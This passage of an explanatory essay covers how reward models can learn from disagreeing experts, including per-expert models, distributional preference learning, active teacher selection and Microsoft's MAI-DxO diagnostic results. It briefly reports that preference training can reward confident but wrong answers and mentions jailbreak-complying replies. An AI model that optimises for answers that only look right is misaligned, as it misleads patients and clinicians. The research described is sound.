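Deliberation also takes a lot of time. Each expert spent roughly 300 hours on the tutoring codebook. That may be worthwhile for a standard that thousands of people will use, but not for one consultant's letters.

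### Models that keep experts' views apart

A developer can also record who gave each answer and fit a separate model for each expert. In the averaging example, one model would predict 0.95 and the other 0.05. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that a single Bradley–Terry-style model can't represent a mixture of different people.

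The contested pair becomes useful when the model treats experts separately. Suppose a new expert joins and is equally likely to belong to either group. If she picks A, the chance that she belongs to the first group rises to 0.95, and the predicted chance that she would pick A again rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. Her answer provides about 0.71 bits of information about which group she belongs to. If the groups also differ on other cases, the same answer helps predict her choices there too.

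But separate models need more data. If a pooled model needs 300 answers, fully separate models of three experts could need 300 from each. Sharing what the experts have in common reduces the data needed, but a new expert may not fit any existing group. A model of an expert also can't be more consistent than the expert.

Jafari and colleagues recommend jury learning, in which a model predicts how different annotators would judge a case and the developer decides which annotators' predicted judgments count. They also suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before rating anything, so that developers can see which outlook each rating reflects. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its work. This is harder for a general chatbot because its developer doesn't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

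If the developer has no record of who answered, a reward model can still learn a distribution of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. A reply that experts consider mediocre usually beats bad replies and loses to good ones, while a reply that half of them love and half reject wins about half its comparisons against both. A wide distribution can represent this second pattern, which a single score can't.

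Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on ratings from two groups given different instructions. One group had judged how helpful and honest a chatbot's answers were, and the other had judged whether it avoided helping with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which instructions each rater had followed. Penalising answers with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

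In professional work, penalising disagreement among experts has the drawback of favouring replies that nobody strongly objects to. A mental-health chatbot might then give a bland referral, which some experts would consider a failure. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending contested cases to a person instead. This is safer, but it uses experts' time on the cases that are hardest to judge.

A separate distribution for each reply also hides which opinions come from the same group. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that tasks with several connected steps need a complete reward function or policy for each group. For example, some psychiatrists may want a chatbot to refer a user to a crisis line and then stop, while others want it to keep listening and make the referral later. A chatbot that mixes the two plans might postpone the referral to keep listening,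 then stop before making it.

### Adapting to one user

When a model is used by one expert, it can learn her standard without her whole department having to agree on one. This suits a consultant who signs her own discharge letters, and a few dozen corrections may be enough for the model to learn her style preferences.

Adapting a model to each consultant can't settle questions that affect other people. If two consultants treat the same patient and their models give different advice about driving, the patient still has to choose which advice to follow. Each model also learns its consultant's mistakes along with her preferences. A hospital might therefore let each consultant set the order and tone of her letters but require the same drug checks for everyone.

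### Choosing whom to ask

Experts who share the same goal can still differ in reliability and cost. Freedman and colleagues study how a learner should choose between them. At each step, the learner can act on what it already knows or pay to ask one expert to compare two items. An expert with reliability $\beta$ picks the better item with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is the difference in value between the items.

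In one example, a system recommends academic conferences and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. Applied papers have a relevance of 8 and benchmark papers 5, so the difference is $d = 3$. A professor with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, one with $\beta = 0.01$ is right 50.7% of the time, and one with $\beta = 50$ is almost never wrong. Asking all three equally often would waste most of the questions on the first two.

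A less reliable teacher can be more informative. The professor with $\beta = 50$ would give the same answer whether the difference was 3 or 30. One with $\beta = 1$ would be right about 95% of the time at a difference of 3 and practically always at 30, so how often she errs reveals the size of the difference. RLHF also uses this information.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues' method beat methods that ask questions for a fixed period and then stop. It also did better when it could choose which teacher to ask, rather than only when to ask. But the researchers kept the problem small enough to update the learner's beliefs exactly, which isn't possible for a reward model with billions of parameters.

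They also assume that all the teachers want the same thing, and the method could fail badly if the teachers' goals differ. Suppose three of four experts usually prefer A and the fourth prefers B 95% of the time. A learner that assumes a shared goal will conclude that A is better. It can't assign a reliability below zero, so it will treat the fourth expert as answering at random and ignore her. It might also ignore Psychiatrist C, who applied a strict standard consistently.

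The learner can also choose the question and the expert together. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects teachers by their known error rates and notes that this is easy to combine with methods for selecting questions. The averaging example shows why this can help. Asking a new expert about the contested pair gives 0.71 bits of information, but asking someone whose group is already known gives none, because the only remaining uncertainty is noise in her answer. Wu and colleagues' system also chooses both, using publications to match experts to questions, but it needs reliable information about what each person knows.

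### When feedback rewards what looks right

An expert can reward only what she can see, so she may prefer a confident letter with a plausible but wrong diagnosis to a hesitant letter with the right one. Training on that preference makes the model more likely to write confident letters with wrong diagnoses. The problem gets worse as models improve, because their mistakes become harder to spot.

Psychiatrist A gave the example of a reply that tells someone they are doing fine. It may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. The rater doesn't see the delay, so they may give the reply a high score.

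Experts may also base their ratings of different qualities on one overall impression. The psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, although a severe harm can be unlikely. If a fluent style improves the overall impression, it could also raise a reply's safety score.

Asking more experts helps only if their mistakes are mostly independent and each is right more often than not. Suppose a rare disease looks like a common one, and each physician chooses correctly between them only 40% of the time. If nine physicians vote independently, the majority is right only 27% of the time. A reward model trained on many such comparisons learns the same 60–40 preference for the wrong diagnosis, and weakly penalised training again raises it to 98%.

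Developers can reduce this risk by changing what the expert sees before she answers. She could check each claim against the patient's record, or judge a diagnosis after the test results have arrived. Both take longer than choosing the better-looking letter, and the second also delays the feedback, possibly by months.

### What experts can teach a more accurate model

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, did much better than physicians. The company announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and what to look for in the physical examination. It then orders tests, revising its hypotheses as it goes and ordering more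 tests if necessary.

The benchmark had two parts. One contained 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other contained more ordinary cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the following results:

| | Hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
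| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | – |
| Physicians without references | 22% | – |
| Physicians on emergency cases | – | 47% |

The physicians worked alone, but a hospital would normally involve specialists or a team in cases this difficult. The cases were simulations, and the study didn't measure whether patients would have received better treatment. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

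Even so, the results make it hard to justify treating a single generalist's opinion as the correct answer for such cases. If a physician with references had labelled the hard cases, about 64% of the labels would have been wrong. A model can sometimes become more accurate than its teachers when their mistakes are scattered, because training averages them out, but this is much less likely when they all miss the same rare disease.

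However, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, describes the system as co-designed with physicians. Adding MAI-DxO's step-by-step procedure to off-the-shelf models from several companies raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The paper's headline figures don't show how much of this gain came from the physicians' ideas, but people can teach a model a good way to gather evidence even if they are less accurate than the model at reaching the final answer.

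Experts also know things that a diagnostic benchmark leaves out. A consultant may know that the local laboratory takes a week to return results for a certain test, that a patient can't travel to another hospital, or that GPs overlook instructions at the bottom of a letter. Making a model's diagnoses more accurate doesn't teach it any of this.

### Facts, requirements and values

Whether a model should defer to an expert therefore depends on the kind of question. A discharge letter can raise at least three:

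| Kind of question | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does the patient have a blood clot in the lung? | A scan, or sometimes the later course of the illness |
| Requirement | Should the follow-up date come first? | The needs of the people who use the letter, and the hospital's rules |
| Value | Is a small risk at home better than another week in hospital? | The patient's choice, within limits set by the hospital and the law |

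On factual questions, developers can often train and test a model on outcomes instead of expert opinions. But outcome data can have gaps. If only patients who looked ill were scanned, the data will contain few clots in patients who looked well. In suicide prevention, outcomes are rare and slow to appear, and expert judgment is a poor substitute for them. Psychiatrist A said that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found clinical judgment only marginally better than chance. So when the psychiatrists rated the likelihood of harm, they were making a kind of forecast that experts are known to make badly.

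Outcomes can inform decisions about requirements and values but can't settle them alone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users seek help after a short referral to a crisis line, and one comes to serious harm. After a longer, warmer reply, 400 of 1,000 seek help and two come to serious harm. Psychiatrists A and B could accept all four numbers and still choose different replies.

Diagnosis also requires a value judgment when tests cost money. In the 2025 results, one version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an estimated \$2,397 per case, and another diagnosed 85.5% correctly at \$7,184. For 1,000 such patients, the more expensive version would make 56 more correct diagnoses and cost about \$4.8 million more, or roughly \$85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. More accurate data could improve that estimate, but someone would still have to decide whether the extra diagnoses are worth the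 money.

People other than experts also have a claim to make such decisions. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and community health workers may have different views on how an AI system should behave, and that relying only on clinicians lets one group define the right answer. Including more people would probably increase disagreement, but it would also make clear whose values the model follows.

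A simple comparison between two letters mixes all three kinds of question. The consultant may reject one because the diagnosis is wrong, because the follow-up date is hard to find, or because she would keep the patient in hospital longer. Asking her "Is anything in this letter false?" can separate a factual objection, which someone can check against the evidence, from a preference that the model should attribute to her.
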